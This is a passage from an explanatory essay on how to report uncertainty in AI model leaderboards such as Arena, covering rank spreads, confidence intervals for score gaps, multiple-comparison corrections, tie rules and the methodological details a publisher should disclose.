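The condition gives a quick way to find the pairs of models that a choice could reorder. Once the ratings are computed under both options, no pair can flip if its gap is wider than the largest change in rating minus the smallest. In the two Arena lists with and without ties, matched scores rose by between 17 and 25 points, so the tie rule can reorder those models only if they are within 8 points of each other. Style control shifted GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Opus by 28 points relative to each other, enough to reverse a 24-point gap.

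Adding up these ranges gives only a rough limit on the effect of several choices together, because one choice can change the effect of another. In the example of U and V, when ties counted as half-wins, U led by 17 points and the prior shifted the two models by 12 points relative to each other. Discarding ties increased the lead to 36 points, but it also increased the shift to about 42, more than the lead. A builder can use the quick check to set aside pairs that are far apart and run every combination for the rest.

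More votes reduce random error and the effect of a prior, but the effect of a tie rule, a style adjustment or a choice of prompts settles at a fixed size, and so does the gap between two models' scores. If that effect is larger than the gap, the models' order will depend on the choice however many votes are added.

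## Reporting a ranking with its uncertainty

Published rankings usually quantify the uncertainty from having a limited number of votes, though this figure is easy to misread. They usually don't quantify the uncertainty from choices such as priors and tie rules.

### Raw rank and rank spread

Arena used to let models share a rank when their confidence intervals overlapped. Since November 2025 it has given every model its own raw rank, which is its place by score, and printed a rank spread beside it. If $L$ and $U$ are the lower and upper ends of a model's 95% confidence interval, Arena computes the ends of model $i$'s spread as

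$$\text{best}_i = 1 + \#\{j \neq i : L_j > U_i\}, \qquad \text{worst}_i = 1 + \#\{j \neq i : U_j > L_i\}$$

where $\#$ counts models. The best rank assumes that model $i$'s true rating is at the top of its interval and every other model's is at the bottom. The worst rank assumes the reverse.

These are the first four models for the week of 23 to 29 November 2026, with scores from 凤凰网科技. The other columns are calculated from the rounded scores, so a spread could be off by one place.

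| Model | Score | Interval | Rank spread | Gap to first | Margin on that gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1527 ± 10 | 1517–1537 | 1–4 | – | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1520 ± 5 | 1515–1525 | 1–4 | 7 | 11.2 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1512 ± 8 | 1504–1520 | 1–10 | 15 | 12.8 |
| Muse Wonder | 1512 ± 6 | 1506–1518 | 1–8 | 15 | 11.7 |

Carbon's worst rank is 4 because three other intervals reach above 1517. Its own interval is wide because it had only 4,255 votes, against 28,856 for Argon.

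Until July 2025, Arena computed its intervals with a bootstrap, refitting the ratings to many resampled sets of votes. It now uses a closed-form equation based on the central limit theorem. With enough votes, the errors in the ratings are close to normally distributed, and Arena can calculate their spread from a single fit. Arena found that the two methods gave very similar intervals and that the new one took a fraction of the computation.

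A bootstrap is less reliable when it records each model's rank in every resample, instead of its score, and the reported interval is the middle 95% of those ranks. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) tested this method in simulations in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*. The intervals contained the true ranks about 98% of the time when no models were tied, but only 66% of the time when some were. Every resample starts from the observed gaps between models, so a model that is ahead by luck stays ahead in most resamples.

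### Overlapping intervals do not prove a tie

In early September 2026 the top two text models were rated 1507 ± 5 and 1505 ± 4, according to 凤凰网科技. Those votes did not show which model was better. If the second model had scored 1499, the intervals would still overlap, because the first starts at 1502 and the second ends at 1503, but the 8-point gap would be statistically clear. When the errors are independent, their variances add, so the margin on the gap is $\sqrt{5^2 + 4^2} \approx 6.4$ points. The overlap test in effect adds the two margins to get 9, which assumes that both ratings are wrong by their full margins in opposite directions.

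The November list has a real case. Carbon's interval overlaps Neon's, but the gap of 15 points exceeds its margin of 12.8.

According to Arena's announcement, two models are also tied if their rank spreads overlap, which is an even looser rule. Claude Opus 5.5, in fifth place with 1507 ± 6, has a best rank of 3, so its spread overlaps Carbon's. Yet the two models' confidence intervals don't overlap, and their scores differ by 20 points with a margin of 11.7.

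Corotto, in *Comparative Confidence Intervals*, calls the overlap rule a myth and recommends drawing error bars that would make it true. If the margins are equal and the errors independent, this means dividing each margin by $\sqrt{2}$, so ± 5 becomes ± 3.5. The shorter bar is then only an 83% interval for the rating itself, which the caption has to explain.

Failing to find a difference between two models does not show that they are equal. To show that, the publisher needs a margin of indifference, a gap too small to matter. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) suggests setting this margin in advance from knowledge of the field. Suppose it is 10 points, which gives the higher-rated model a 51.4% chance of winning. Claude Opus 4.6 (1503 ± 3) and Claude Opus 4.7 (1501 ± 4) differ by 2 ± 5 points. This whole interval lies within the margin, so they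 are equal for practical purposes. Carbon and Argon differ by 7 ± 11 points, which is compatible with a tie or an 18-point lead. Labeling both pairs "tied" would hide the fact that only the first pair has been shown to be practically equal.

### Shared opponents

All these margins assume independent errors, and the errors in a Bradley-Terry fit are not independent. If $m_A$ and $m_B$ are the two margins and $\rho$ is the correlation between the errors, the margin on the gap is

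$$\sqrt{m_A^2 + m_B^2 - 2\rho\, m_A m_B}$$

If two models have faced the same opponents and those opponents are rated too high, both models are rated too high as well, and the shared error cancels when one rating is subtracted from the other. A correlation of 0.5 reduces the September margin from 6.4 to 4.6 points. Battles between the two models have the opposite effect, because a lucky win raises one rating and lowers the other. A correlation of −0.5 increases the margin to 7.8 points. In a pool of only two models, with ratings centred on their average, the correlation is −1 and the margin on the gap is the sum of the two models' margins. Checking whether the two intervals overlap is an exact test of the gap only in this case.

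The publisher can calculate $\rho$ because the fit yields the covariance of every pair of ratings, but readers can't recover it from a list of scores and margins. Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026), in *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, therefore use intervals for the gaps between ratings. If these intervals place $a$ models clearly above model $i$ and $b$ models clearly below it, in a pool of $M$, then model $i$ ranks between $1+a$ and $M-b$.

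### Many comparisons at once

With a 95% margin, about 5% of comparisons between equal models show a false difference. Ten equal models form 45 pairs, so we would expect about two false differences. The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of pairs, which makes each margin 1.66 times as wide. The September margin grows from 6.4 to 10.6 points, so the 8-point gap is no longer clear. Correcting for all 90,951 pairs in Arena's pool makes each margin about 2.6 times as wide.

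How much to correct for multiple comparisons depends on the question. A buyer who chose two models to compare before looking at the list needs no correction. Someone asking where one model ranks should correct for all of that model's comparisons, and someone drawing conclusions from the whole list should correct for every pair.

*Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighbourhoods and Academic Achievement* (Mogstad, Romano and colleagues, 2024) developed the method that Avelar Menendez and colleagues extend to prompts. In its ranking of the 50 most populous US commuting zones by social mobility, the ranges of possible ranks were narrow. The ranking became much less informative when all zones were included, and a list of 427 models has the same problem.

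Arena's rule does not explicitly correct for multiple comparisons, but its overlap test is strict enough to have a similar effect. With equal margins of error and independent errors, two models' intervals separate only when the gap between their scores would still be significant after a correction for nine comparisons. The rank spread is therefore too wide for a model with few close rivals and too narrow for one with many.

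Neuhof and Benjamini computed rank intervals for 45 models from about 140,000 public Arena battles. They used Holm's procedure, which tests the clearest difference against the strictest threshold and relaxes the threshold as comparisons are settled. Their intervals matched Arena's spreads for about half of the models, including the whole top ten. Most of the others were wider by up to three places at either end, and these were mainly in the crowded middle of the ranking. GPT-4.1's interval, for example, was 9–20 instead of Arena's 10–19. Only the last-placed model's interval was narrower.

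If the errors are independent, Holm's procedure would narrow Carbon's range on the November 2026 list from 1–4 to 1–2. Neon's range only narrowly excludes first place, so rounding in the scores could change that.

### Doubts that the intervals leave out

Arena's intervals cover only sampling error, not the choice of tie rule or filter, and even sampling error depends on what the analyst treats as the sample. Neuhof and Benjamini showed this with 15 models on the knowledge test MMLU, using 57 subjects, 100 questions per subject and 100 wordings of the prompt. When they treated every answer as a separate observation, each model had a rank of its own. When they treated the subjects as a sample from all possible subjects, the intervals overlapped, and three models could have been fourth. The average scores were the same in both analyses. The narrow intervals are correct for this exact set of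 questions, but most readers also care how the models would do on others.

Votes can be correlated in a similar way, since one visitor may cast many. Suppose each visitor votes ten times and the results of any two votes by the same visitor have a correlation of 0.1. The variance is then 1.9 times as large as for independent votes, so the margins of error should be 38% wider.

A buyer choosing a model for an untested task needs another kind of interval. In *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, Neuhof and Benjamini compute a model's range of ranks on each task, then drop the most extreme endpoints across tasks. The remaining range predicts the model's rank on a new task, provided that task resembles the tested ones. When a model's rank varies across tasks, more data per task narrows this interval only slightly. In their test on 51 tabular datasets, two leading methods had the same overall interval,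 one because its ranks were uncertain on most datasets and the other because it did well on some and badly on others.

Rankings for one type of prompt are based on fewer votes, so they should have wider ranges. Avelar Menendez and colleagues used Arena votes to rank ten models by prompt category. A list without ranges would show Qwen-Max first on mathematics and Grok-4 first on prompts tagged only as specific, but Qwen-Max's rank had a range of 1 to 7, while Grok-4's had a range of 1 to 1.

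### Adding the doubt from method choices

The audit described earlier ranks each model under every combination of defensible settings. The simplest way to publish the result is to add a column beside the rank spread showing how far each model's rank moves across those settings. For the Anthropic model that rises from 11th to 9th when Arena leaves out ties, the spread is 6–20 with ties and 4–16 without. The publisher could print "9–11 across tie rules" next to the usual spread.

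Merging the two spreads gives 4–20. If each spread contains the true rank under its own rule at least 95% of the time, the merged range does too, whichever rule is right. But merged ranges grow with every setting included, and they don't show how much of the uncertainty comes from each source. Here the shortage of votes matters more than the tie rule, which moved the model by only two places. I would print the columns separately.

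*Tiers* are easier to read than ranges, but they can mislead. Carbon and Neon are clearly different, but Argon is not clearly different from either of them (its gap with Neon is 8 points, with a margin of 9.4). Argon therefore belongs with both, which separate tiers cannot show. If the first tier contains every model not clearly worse than the leader, it holds Carbon and Argon, and Neon starts the second tier even though it is not clearly worse than Argon. The publisher should state that two models in different tiers may not be clearly different.

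A shortlist may need only three groups. *Low Rank for Rank* (2026) sorts models into those certainly in the top $K$, those certainly outside it, and those the data leave unresolved. A model is certainly in if its worst rank is $K$ or better, and certainly out if its best rank is worse than $K$. For the November rank spreads with $K = 5$, only Carbon and Argon are certainly in the top five, and the other eight models in the top ten are unresolved.

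The most accurate format is a partial order, which ranks A above B only when the interval for their gap excludes zero under every defensible setting, and otherwise leaves the pair unordered. These rankings never contradict each other if every interval uses the same confidence level. If A ranks above B and B ranks above C, the gap between A and C is the sum of the other two gaps, and its margin of error is at most the sum of their margins, so A also ranks above C. A partial order of 427 models is awkward to print, but a website could easily let readers select five models and see which pairs are ordered.

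### The case for a plain order

Publishers know that most readers want to see which model is first. Arena's overview page for 22 November 2026 lists the text models in order and describes the leader as "7 points above rank 2", but gives no margins of error or rank spreads. When Carbon first appeared in mid-November, 凤凰网科技 put its first place in the headline, then explained in the article that its 4-point lead was within the margin of error.

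A good argument for ranking models by score alone is that someone who has to choose one model, and cares only about votes, should take the one with the highest score, however small its lead. Carbon leads Argon by 7 points, with a margin of error of 11.2, so the chance that Carbon is really stronger is about 89% if nothing else favours either model. If Argon is stronger, it is probably by very little. The average loss from choosing Carbon is 0.3 rating points, counting the loss as zero when Carbon is the right choice.

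That argument fails once anything else matters to the choice. In November, Claude Fable 5 ranked one place above Claude Opus 4.6, with a lead of 1 ± 5 points, but cost twice as much per token. A buyer who saw only the order could pay double for a model that may be no better. An order alone also makes small changes look important. The same weekly table showed Opus 4.6 up one place and Claude Fable 5.2 down one, on a difference of a single point. A rank of 1 also looks the same however weak the evidence is. In another Arena list, the leader had 1,022 votes and a rank spread of 1–13.

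Every page that shows the ranking should keep the order and give each model's spread in the same row. Headlines can include some of the uncertainty too, since "first or second" is hardly longer than "first".

### What to publish with the list

A reader who wants to check a ranking, or repeat it with other settings, needs the following:

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Rating method | The formula; for the Elo method, also the starting ratings, step size and vote order |
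| Prior | Its centre and its standard deviation in rating points, or that there is none |
| Tie rule | How ties and "both are bad" votes count, and the number of tie parameters |
| Filters | Each rule and the share of votes it removes |
| Weights | The weight of each battle, test or category, and how the site chooses pairings |
| Pool | Every model in the fit, including those missing from the list, and the model or average that fixes the scale |
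| Date | The first and last votes, and the day of the fit |
| Intervals | The confidence level, what counts as one observation, and any correction for many comparisons |
| Code | The exact version that produced the list |
| Data | The votes, or at least the wins, losses and ties for each pair |

The pool of models used to compute a ranking is easy to overlook. Since August 2025, Arena's vote totals have included battles against models not shown on the list, because those battles still help to rate the others. LMArena has released its ranking code and a sample of votes. When privacy prevents the release of prompts, outsiders can still use counts of the results for each pair of models to recompute the ranking with a different prior, tie rule or pool. These counts aren't enough to check the filters or a style adjustment.

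The publisher should fix these choices before seeing which models they favour. Suppose two models are equally strong and five settings are defensible. If each setting were equally likely to put either model first, independently of the others, someone who tried all five would have a 97% chance of finding one that put their preferred model first. Real settings share the same votes, so the true chance is lower, but still above the 50% from a single setting fixed in advance. No confidence interval accounts for that search, and a publisher with commercial ties to a developer will find it hard to prove it didn't search.

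Some choices have to depend on the data, such as dropping tests on which all models score alike. For these, Neuhof and Benjamini recommend splitting the data, using one part to choose which tests to keep and the other to compute the intervals.

Rules also need to change when someone finds a fault in them, and a dated log lets readers distinguish those changes from changes in the models. In October 2025, Arena removed prompts that only looked like code, such as formatted text, from its coding category. In its log, Arena explained why, noted that the new rule also applies to old votes, and warned that the category is now smaller. A fuller entry would include rankings computed from the same votes under both rules, to show how the rule change alone affected the ranks.
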